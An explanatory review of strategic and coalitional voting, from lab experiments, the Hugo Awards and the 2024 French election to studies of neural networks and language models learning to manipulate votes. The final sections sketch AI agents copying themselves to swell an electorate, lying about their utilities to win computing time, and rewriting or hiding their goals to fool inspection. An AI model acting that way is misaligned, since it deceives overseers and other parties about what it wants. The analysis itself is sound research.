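Voters can use past results as they would a poll. In *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*, Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996) kept each group of 14 together for eight elections. The groups again had four, four and six supporters of the three candidates, and the payoffs were about a third higher than before. The Condorcet loser won 26% of the plurality elections without polls and 20% of those with polls, counting a tie as a fraction of a win. The main change from the earlier experiment was in the elections without polls, where the Condorcet loser had won 88%. The two experiments differ in other small ways, but the most likely explanation is that voters could now see which majority candidate had done better in the previous election.

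The groups without polls used their election histories in different ways. In three of the six groups, one majority candidate pulled ahead early and then won every remaining election. In another, two voters kept voting for the trailing majority candidate, and the leading majority candidate tied with the Condorcet loser six times in a row.

In one group, the minority gave up an election it expected to lose in order to break up the coalition against it. In the fifth election, several of the Condorcet loser's supporters voted for the trailing majority candidate, who still lost. The extra votes encouraged some of that candidate's own supporters to return, which split the majority again, and the Condorcet loser tied for first place in the next two elections. The manipulation test cannot detect a plan like this because it covers only one vote at a time.

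In two groups with polls, the majority voters alternated between electing their two candidates, which is also impossible in a single vote.

Forsythe and colleagues ran the same elections under other rules. The Condorcet loser won 19% of the approval elections without polls and 10% of the Borda elections, so plurality did worst. The difference between plurality and the other two rules falls just short of statistical significance, and each combination of voting rule and polling had only one session, with 28 people. Holding many elections does not make up for having few independent groups, because how a group votes in its eighth election depends on the previous seven.

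### What a coalition needs to know

The majority in these experiments had two equally good candidates to choose from. Granic (2016), in *The Problem of the Divided Majority*, added a compromise that was better for the group as a whole. Seven voters chose among four options in a series of eight elections, with these payoffs in experimental currency:

| Number of voters | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
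| 2 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 80 |
| Group total | 440 | 460 | 500 | 560 |

B wins a sincere plurality vote with three votes, although the other four voters rank it last. Those four can elect A, C or D instead, but if B's supporters keep voting for B, all four have to vote for the same one. D is the Condorcet winner and has the highest total payoff, but no voter ranks it first.

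Under plurality, participants mostly elected D when they knew everyone's payoffs, but almost never did when they knew only their own payoffs and the results of past elections. With experience, they still learned to form coalitions that kept B from winning, but around worse options. D gets no votes in a sincere plurality election, so a voter who sees only past results cannot tell that everyone finds it acceptable. Groups using approval or Borda ballots elected D at high rates even without information about one another's preferences, because those ballots let voters support a second choice alongside their first.

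In the experiment in *Multicandidate Elections*, participants who knew the distribution of voters' preferences concentrated their votes on one candidate, who almost always won. When they were uncertain about the distribution, they mostly voted sincerely, for the candidate they liked best. This fits Myatt's theory that voters coordinate incompletely when they have only private evidence about their allies. A committee whose members have discussed their goals at length is therefore more vulnerable to coalitions than one whose members vote without talking. It is also more likely to find a good compromise, according to Granic's evidence.

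Changing the voting rule may affect behaviour less than one would expect. *Run-off Elections in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Gallego and colleagues, 2022) found that people coordinated strongly under both plurality and a two-round system, even though a two-round system often lets a voter support a favourite in the first round and compromise in the second. According to the summary in *Replicating "Run-off elections in the laboratory"* (Hausladen, Hu and Levin), coordination was greater under plurality only when voters were sufficiently divided over which candidate they preferred. The winners differed little between the two systems.

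In laboratory studies, the experimenter sets the preferences and can therefore recognise an insincere ballot with near certainty. *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Gallego and colleagues, 2019), an earlier draft of the same study, points out other advantages. Countries choose their own voting rules, perhaps to suit the way their citizens already vote, and both candidates and voters adapt to the rules. An experimenter can assign the rule and hold the candidates fixed. The drawback is that a participant with a dollar at stake and no feelings about "candidate B" may find it much easier to switch than a lifelong party supporter.

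### Strategic voters in real elections

Strategic voters are hard to count because a secret ballot shows neither the voter's favourite nor the reason for the vote. Researchers also have to distinguish *strategic* voters, who consider where their vote could make a difference, from *misaligned* voters, who vote for someone other than their favourite. Many strategic voters are not misaligned, because their favourite is a leading candidate and is also their best strategic choice. In a two-candidate election, for example, every voter could be strategic without any being misaligned.

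Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, used data from a Japanese general election to estimate how many voters were strategic and how many cast misaligned votes, meaning votes for a candidate other than their favorite. A sincere voter's choice doesn't depend on which candidates have a chance, so if similar places vote differently in districts where different candidates are competitive, strategic voting is a likely reason. They estimated that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of these strategic voters cast misaligned votes, or at most about 3.6% of all voters.

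The estimates are ranges because the model allows several election outcomes for the same preferences, and the data are not enough to determine which one voters expected. They also depend on modelling choices. In an earlier draft with the same title, Kawai and Watanabe (2010) estimated that 75.3% to 80.3% of voters were strategic and that 2.4% to 5.5% of those strategic voters cast misaligned votes. In both versions, strategic voters are common and misaligned votes are rare.

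Coalitions can matter even when the share of misaligned votes is low. In the nine-agent vote, the coalition that makes B win needs only two misaligned ballots, and the other seven agents would vote for their favourites even if all nine were strategic. In a close district, 3% of the voters can easily decide the result. The share of misaligned votes also depends on how many people support a candidate with no chance, since they have the most reason to switch. The share of these supporters who switch would be a better measure of people's willingness to manipulate, and it is higher than the share for the whole electorate.

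Many majorities fail to unite. *Majority Lost* (Capozza, Durante and George, 2026) combined constituency results with measures of party ideology in 96 countries. In 20% to 30% of multiparty elections since 1940, the Condorcet winner lost, and in about 10% the Condorcet loser won. These failures were most common under plurality. Where a Condorcet loser won under plurality, a coalition had enough votes to stop it but did not vote together. However, the study infers voters' rankings from the parties' positions, and a voter who likes a party for its leader or local record may rank the parties differently.

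Capozza and colleagues also tested whether polls would help, in four experiments with more than 4,000 people around elections in India. Constituency polls moved voting intentions by at most two percentage points, although people somewhat revised their beliefs about who could win. Undecided voters reacted more and became seven points more likely to support a party with a real chance. In the 1993 laboratory experiment, by contrast, polls had cut the Condorcet loser's victories by more than half. The best explanation for the difference is probably that voters in real elections are attached to their parties. Capozza and colleagues suggest that many voters value expressing support for their party, which they can still do after seeing a poll.

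### Incentives under plurality and instant-runoff

Dellis and Kröger (2024) write in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?* that a primary argument for instant-runoff voting is that people will vote sincerely because it is too complex for them to vote strategically. Eggers and Nowacki (2024), in *Susceptibility to Strategic Voting*, give a reason that does not depend on confusion. They found that an individual's expected gain from casting the best possible ballot instead of a sincere one was smaller under instant-runoff than under plurality. They calculated this using voters' preferences from election surveys in many countries, allowing for uncertainty about the other votes.

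Part of the reason is how voters' incentives respond to one another. Under plurality, when some supporters of a weak candidate desert it, the rest have even less hope of winning and more reason to follow. Instant-runoff often works the other way. Take 100 voters:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | R | M | L |
| 34 | L | M | R |
| 17 | M | R | L |
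| 14 | M | L | R |

Instant-runoff voting eliminates M, and R then beats L by 52 to 48. If two L supporters put M first, L is eliminated instead and M beats R by 65 to 35. The other 32 L supporters would gain nothing by joining in. A voter who abandons L because of a poor forecast also risks eliminating it from a contest it could have won.

This agrees with the simulations on FairVote's election data, although those gave coalitions full information, whereas Eggers and Nowacki study individuals who have to guess. Both calculate what voters could gain, and neither shows that people would take the opportunity. The experiments on two-round voting suggest some caution here, since in many cases where participants had less need to coordinate, they did so about as much as under plurality.

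### A slate at the 2015 Hugo Awards

Most coalitions in elections are loose and leave no record of who joined. The 2015 nominations for the Hugo Awards, which are prizes for science fiction and fantasy, are a rare case in which a coalition's organisers published their plan in advance. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention choose the winners in two stages, the first of which is nomination. In 2015 each member could nominate up to five works in a category, and the five with the most nominations became finalists. This is the approval rule with up to five marks per voter and five winners.

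Two campaigns, the Sad Puppies and the Rabid Puppies, published largely overlapping lists of works for their supporters to nominate. In the short-story category, 1,174 members nominated 728 different stories. All five finalists came from the lists, even though the most popular story was on only 230 ballots, just under 20%.

A fifth of the voters can take every place by nominating the same stories. Suppose 20 of 100 members all nominate one slate of five stories. The other 80 form five groups of 16. The members of each group all nominate a different popular story from the other groups, and each member adds four stories that nobody else names. Each story on the slate gets 20 nominations and each popular story gets 16, so the slate takes all five places. The 80 members lose despite being the majority because they spread their nominations over 325 stories.

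Jameson Quinn and Bruce Schneier analysed a replacement in *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs*. The convention's members adopted it under the name "E Pluribus Hugo" and first used it in 2017. It changes the counting but lets people nominate as before:

1. Each ballot has one point, which it divides equally among the works it names that are still in the contest.
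2. The count finds the two works with the fewest points and eliminates whichever of them appears on fewer ballots.
3. Ballots that named the eliminated work divide their point among their remaining works, and the process repeats until only the finalists are left.

In the example, the stories with one nomination are eliminated first. Each group of 16 then gives its popular story 16 points, while the 20 slate voters still divide their 20 points among five stories, at 4 points each. The slate's stories now have the fewest points, so the next eliminations are among them. With each elimination, the points for each remaining slate story rise, from 4 to 5, then to 6.7, 10 and finally 20. When one slate story is left, it has more points than any popular story, so the last elimination removes a popular one. (Ties in this example are broken by a random draw.) The finalists are one slate story and four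 others, which is proportional to the slate voters' 20% share of the members.

Coordination still helps under the new rule, because a group that agrees on one good story can get it onto the list, while people with scattered tastes may get nothing. The rule mainly removes the advantage a group gets when its members all list the same five stories on their ballots.

In 2015 the other members could respond only in the final vote, which used instant-runoff and included the option "No Award". Nearly 6,000 people voted. "No Award" won in five categories, in each of which every finalist had come from the slates. The opponents could stop the slates' candidates from winning but could not elect a work that the slates had kept off the ballot.

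This differs from a coalitional manipulation under plurality in several ways. The nomination stage had five winners, and a member with a spare line on the ballot could support a slate without giving up a favourite. Nobody can say how many of the ballots were insincere, because some supporters may have admired every work on the list, while others may have nominated works they had not read. The organisers only had to expect, correctly, that the other nominations would be spread across many works, and did not need to know anyone else's ballot.

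### Withdrawals in the 2024 French election

France elects the 577 members of its National Assembly in separate constituencies. A candidate can win in the first round with more than half of the votes, if turnout is high enough. Otherwise the top two go through to a second round, along with anyone else who won votes from at least 12.5% of registered voters. The second round uses plurality, so when three candidates run, a majority can split its votes between two of them and lose to the third.

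In the first round of the 2024 election, the far-right National Rally and its allies won about a third of the vote and came first in nearly 300 constituencies. High turnout had helped an unusual number of third-placed candidates qualify for the second round. Over the next two days, 224 candidates withdrew, mainly to avoid splitting the vote against the National Rally. Most of them belonged to the left-wing alliance or President Macron's centrist one.

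| Second-round contests | Before withdrawals | After withdrawals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four candidates | 5 | 2 |
| Three candidates | 306 | 89 |
| Two candidates | 190 | 409 |
| One candidate | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that in one constituency the National Rally has 40% of the vote, the left 32% and the centre 28%. If all three stay in and nobody changes their vote, the National Rally wins. If the centrist withdraws, the left needs to gain over eight points more of the centre's 28 than the National Rally does to win. For example, if 16 of those points go to the left, six go to the National Rally and the other six abstain, the left wins by 48 to 46.

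The National Rally and its allies won about 37% of the second-round vote, more than any other group, but finished third with about 140 seats. The left-wing alliance won about 180 and Macron's alliance about 160, all short of the 289 needed for a majority. (Counts differ slightly because some members are hard to classify.) Most forecasts after the first round had put the National Rally well above 200 seats, which suggests that the withdrawals made a large difference. The exact size of that difference is unknown because some voters would have deserted third-placed candidates anyway, as they do in ordinary plurality elections.

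By withdrawing, the candidates here did most of what a coalition of voters has to do under plurality. Their withdrawals were a form of strategic nomination, and they let voters whose candidate had withdrawn vote sincerely between the two who remained. A withdrawal shows everyone which candidate to unite behind, which solved the problem that defeated the majority in the 1993 experiment. Withdrawing was also more reliable than a promise to vote for someone else, because a candidate could not return to the ballot after the deadline.

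The parties were contesting hundreds of constituencies at once, so a left-wing candidate could withdraw in favour of a centrist in one and a centrist could return the favour in another. A group choosing a single joint goal has no second contest. To trade concessions, its members would need side payments or a series of votes, like the one in which Forsythe and colleagues' participants took turns.

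## Evidence from artificial agents

Programs may form coalitions more easily than people do, because they can check every possible ballot before voting and several of them may be copies that reason alike. Researchers have started to test whether programs learn to manipulate votes, but mostly with one manipulator at a time or with voters who cannot communicate. Researchers have also proposed rules for a program that must serve several people who disagree.

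### Neural networks that learn to manipulate

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. Each network controlled one voter in an election with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, while everyone else voted sincerely. Its input was how much its voter liked each candidate, plus one of six kinds of information about the electorate, such as the number of first choices each candidate had, the order of the candidates by first choices, or the winner of each head-to-head contest. Its output was the ranking that its voter submitted.

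Holliday and colleagues measured how much a voter gained over casting a sincere ballot, as a share of the difference in value to the voter between its best and worst candidates. They compared this gain with that of an ideal manipulator who knew every ballot. They also used networks of 26 sizes, because a manipulation that only large networks can learn is presumably harder.

Plurality was highly manipulable, and Borda even more so. Under plurality, networks that saw only the order of the candidates did about as well as networks that saw the scores. This makes sense because a voter whose favourite is far behind mainly needs to know who is in front. With six candidates, the first-choice scores were enough to manipulate plurality but almost useless against the other seven rules.

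Black's rule was also vulnerable, apparently because it sometimes falls back on Borda. The least manipulable rules overall were Minimax (called Maximin in Durand's tests) and Split Cycle, which ignores the weakest majority in every majority cycle. When the simulated voters preferred candidates close to them on a two-dimensional map, even the best networks could not gain by manipulating either rule. Instant-runoff was quite resistant to networks with limited information, although an ideal manipulator could gain more under it than under some other rules. Stable Voting, a refinement of Split Cycle, was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10, when head-to-head ties are possible.

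This ranking applies to lone manipulators, and coalitions can produce a different one. In Durand's model of coalitions with three goals, Maximin resisted manipulation no better than plurality, while instant-runoff resisted it much better than both. A coalition can overcome a larger lead than a single voter, who can change the result only when it is very close. Holliday and colleagues left coalitions for future work, though their code can already handle them.

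The ideal manipulator's gains grew with the number of candidates, but the networks achieved a smaller share of those gains. The method stops at six candidates because a network has to choose among all possible rankings, and there are 720 rankings of six candidates and 5,040 of seven. This limit is unnecessary under plurality, where only the first choice on the ballot counts.

### Elections in which every voter learns

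Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki (2026), in *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*, trained all the voters at once using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and increasingly chooses those that earn more reward. Their elections had up to 40 voters and 20 candidates. The voters cast approval ballots to elect a committee, so the results do not transfer directly to a group choosing one joint goal.

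In some elections, the voters knew one another's preferences, and the researchers had made sure that a voter could gain by lying. The programs consistently learned to misreport, often by withholding approval from their favourite candidate. This can help because the rules are designed to spread representation among the voters, so a voter who already has a representative gets less say over the remaining seats. If the favourite will win anyway, a voter can keep more say by not approving that candidate. When there is only one seat to fill, voters have no such reason to abandon a winning favourite.

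When preferences were private, the programs learned to approve only their top few candidates. Bürgermeister and colleagues count such ballots as truthful because the voter never approves one candidate while leaving out another they prefer. Human participants also voted mostly sincerely when they were unsure of one another's preferences. But the programs often approved too few candidates for the good of the group. Requiring each voter to approve a minimum number of candidates, set at 40% of the number of seats and rounded down, raised total utility in about half of 576 experiments and lowered it in 3%.

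The programs trained independently and could not communicate. The experiment therefore reveals little about whether they would form coalitions if they could talk.

### Language models as voters

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 600 small elections, described in ordinary words, under five rules including plurality. Each election has five voters and three to five candidates. The model receives its own true ranking, the other four ballots, the rule and the tie-breaking order, and then casts the fifth ballot. An exact solver tries every ballot the model could have cast to determine whether lying could have gotten it a better result, and whether it found the best lie. Lying can improve the result in half of the elections.

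The model gets one of four prompts. One asks it to vote according to its true preferences, one asks it to get the best possible winner, and one reminds it that honest voting matters. The fourth addresses it as an expert in social choice and asks for the ballot that gets the best winner. Testing four models would produce 9,600 answers. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have published results for the solver and some simple baselines, but not for language models. They also found no peer-reviewed study that measured how often language models find manipulations in this kind of test.

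The baselines show that the plurality task is easy. A random ballot is a profitable manipulation in 26.9% of the plurality elections that contain one, compared with 22.0% across all five rules. The plurality figure is close to the 26.1% expected if exactly one candidate works in first place, as is usually the case, because a random ballot puts that candidate first with probability 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5, depending on the number of candidates. Since a model has at most five names to try, a capable one will probably find most of the opportunities when asked to look for them. Testing whether it also takes them when asked to vote honestly would be more informative.

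The scoring is flawed under plurality because models must submit a full ranking, and the test counts any departure from the true ranking as insincere. A model that puts its favourite first but swaps its second and third choices has cast a sincere plurality vote, yet the test would record an attempted manipulation.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also describe how to extend the solver to coalitions. It would try every combination of the members' ballots and look for one that helps at least one member and harms none. A stricter version requires every member to gain. Two voters ranking five candidates have 14,400 combinations and three have 1,728,000, but plurality counts only first choices, so there are just 25 and 125 to check. In the nine-agent vote, the two C supporters can vote in nine ways, and they get a better result only if both name B.

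The extension does not specify whether one model would fill in all the coalition's ballots or several models would have to coordinate. One model would only have to do a larger search. Separate models would face the problem that defeated the majority in the 1993 experiment, where participants had no common reason to choose A over B. Copies of one model might solve it by accident. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite work by Yang and others in which language models' votes depended partly on the order of the options. If every copy leaned towards the first option on the list, they could unite behind it without communicating.

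### Choosing one policy for several people

The remaining work is mainly proposals. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) consider a program that acts for several people, each of whom assigns different rewards to the consequences. They treat the choice of the program's *policy*, which specifies what it will do in every situation, as an election in which those people vote. Adding up everyone's rewards instead would give twice the weight to a person whose numbers are twice as large.

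In Alamdari and colleagues' version of plurality, a person votes for every policy that is best by that person's standards, and the policy with the most votes wins. A person can therefore vote for several policies, as agents do when they state their goals as formulas, and this makes the winner hard to find. The researchers prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a policy with even roughly 1/√n of the highest possible vote, where n is the number of people. So if the best policy would satisfy 1,000 people out of 10,000, a fast method might find one that satisfies only about ten.

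Plurality also splits the vote when people choose among a vast number of policies, as it does when a goal combines many issues, so a coalition of two may be enough to win. Alamdari and colleagues simulated a program that monitors five warehouses, each of which can be normal, at risk or in the middle of an incident. The program has six possible actions in each of the 243 resulting situations, so there are about 10^189 possible policies, not counting those that choose actions at random. In these tests, plurality chose the best policy for one randomly selected person and gave almost no weight to anyone else's preferences.

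Results improve considerably when people accept slightly less than their best policy. Under *α-approval*, a person accepts any policy that is at least as good as a share α of all policies. Policies that mix actions at random form a continuous range, so Alamdari and colleagues measure this share as a volume in a space where each point records how often the program would take each action in each situation. Plurality is the case α = 1 and doesn't need the volumes. In the warehouse tests, rewards were far more equal at α = 0.9 than when the program maximised their total. For any α up to about 0.37, there is always a policy that everyone accepts.

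Finding the winner is NP-hard for any α above 7/8, but Alamdari and colleagues give a method that works in practice and uses one yes/no variable per person. They say it needs further improvement to handle more than thousands of people, situations and actions.

They also suggest that manipulation would be difficult if the program inferred people's rewards by watching them. To misreport, a person would have to act so that the program inferred the particular false rewards they wanted it to. This is a reasonable point about people going about their lives, but it is weaker when the agents being watched are programs that can easily stage behaviour.

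### Learning from several people's feedback

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Annotators pick the better of two answers, a scoring function learns to predict their choices, and further training steers the model towards high-scoring answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that if annotators truly disagree, fitting the scoring function aggregates their preferences. The standard method then implicitly uses the Borda rule. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this can give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

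A developer could not simply switch to plurality while keeping the same data. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show that pairwise comparisons do not determine how many people rank each option first. Consider two groups of annotators:

| | Half of the group | Other half | First choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A | A and C, half each |
| Group 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B | B and C, half each |

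Both groups split evenly on every pair of options, so their pairwise results are the same. With ties broken alphabetically, plurality voting elects A in the first group and B in the second.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show how one person can distort methods that maximise total reward. In their example, a program chooses between actions a and b, which differ in two features:

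| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Value to person 1 | Value to person 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Action b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |

Person 1 cares only about the first feature and person 2 only about the second. If both report their preferences truthfully, the program chooses a, which has a total value of 1. But person 1 can pretend to dislike the second feature as much as person 2 likes it. The two reports on that feature then cancel out, so the program chooses b. Person 1 gains 1/4 and person 2 loses 1/2. In the worst case, a single strategic person can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad.

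Making the method strategy-proof can also reduce the total reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k people, any strategy-proof method sometimes achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total. This follows from a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which every strategy-proof method either obeys one fixed person or chooses between two fixed options.

They avoid this result by assuming that the program can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. Their method estimates how much weight each person puts on each feature, then takes the median weight for each feature. To allow for errors in the estimates, it chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. A person can still gain slightly by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as the data grow, provided each person's comparisons cover the relevant features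 well.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) propose a vote on each question the program will face. Under their assumption that a person's welfare is a sum over questions, nobody can gain by voting insincerely on any of them. They prove that a random ballot is also strategy-proof and that a single model can reproduce its average effects.

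These guarantees protect against single manipulators only. Suppose three people care about three features, and the program can set each feature anywhere from −1 to 1:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1's weights | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Person 2's weights | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Person 3's weights | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With accurate estimates, the median method sets every feature to 1, and each person gets 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. If all three claim a weight of −1 on every feature, the method sets every feature to −1 and each person gets +1, just as three members all gained by voting for nobody in the club election. The same trade works if the people vote on three separate questions, as Wojtowicz and colleagues propose. Their random ballot is open to deals like the one in which an A supporter and a C supporter both name B.

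Kim and colleagues' method estimates which first-choice shares are consistent with the comparisons and gives each option a probability that reflects those shares. It also limits how much a group with the same favourite can raise that option's probability by misreporting, and the limit depends on the group's size. A group could make its favourite certain to win only if it included everyone. The limit does not cover misreporting to help a second choice, so it would not rule out the manipulation by the two C supporters in the nine-agent vote, who wanted to help B. It also does not cover coalitions whose members have different favourites.

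### Changing who votes

Misreporting is only one way to influence a collective choice. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, distinguishes decisions about whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. A designer can manipulate each decision, for example by admitting only allies, asking loaded questions or drawing districts to favour one side. Once the system is running, people can still change who votes or what the voters want. Baum deliberately defines manipulation broadly enough to include teaching ethics, so it is not always bad.

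If programs can vote, copying them is an especially easy way to change the electorate. In the nine-agent vote, if C's supporters are programs, adding three copies of them is enough for C to win with 5 votes to A's 4 and B's 3. They don't have to compromise on B or persuade anyone else. Copying would also help C under a random ballot, raising its chance of winning from 2/9 to 5/12. Anonymity makes the problem worse, because a rule that treats all voters alike cannot give copies less weight.

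Copies also make their owner vulnerable. Baum notes that a single attack could change the values of many identical voters at once, and suggests this might be a reason to deny them votes. The group can't decide whether copies get a vote by polling its members, because it first has to decide who the members are.

### Merging agents and rewriting goals

Programs with different goals could also merge into one program. By a 1955 theorem of John Harsanyi, the merged program's utility must be a weighted sum of the originals' utilities if the program maximises expected utility and is indifferent between two options whenever all the original programs are. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the same theorem to justify their measure of welfare.

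Suppose two agents merge and have 100 hours of computing time to divide. If each values every hour equally, the merged program gives all the hours to whichever agent has the greater weight. An agent that does not yet know which of them will be favoured may accept this, since it values an even chance of 100 hours as much as a certain 50. But once an agent learns that it will get nothing, it has a strong reason to back out.

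The division is less extreme when returns diminish. If each agent's utility is the square root of its hours, equal weights give each agent 50 hours. But if one agent convinces the other that its utilities are twice as large, the merged program gives it 80 hours and the other 20. Putting both agents' utilities on the same scale would make this lie useless, but an agent could still gain by claiming that its returns diminish more slowly than they do.

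Artificial agents might try to prevent such lies by inspecting each other's code, but an agent could rewrite its own goals before the inspection. Its new goals would be genuine, yet it would still have gained 30 hours by the standards of its old ones. If both agents did this, they would be back to 50 hours each, with goals that neither had at the start. They could agree to use their original goals instead, perhaps reconstructing them from training records, but an agent as capable as its inspector may be able to hide its original goals.

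Adopting a false goal has the same direct effect on a vote as reporting one, so under a strategy-proof rule an agent gains nothing by it unless the others change their ballots in response. Under plurality, they may well do so. If the two C supporters in the nine-agent vote rewrite their preferences to rank A above B, their refusal to switch to B becomes credible, and the B supporters' best response is to elect C. Comparing the C supporters' ballots with their preferences would not reveal this manipulation, because they have named their true favourite throughout.
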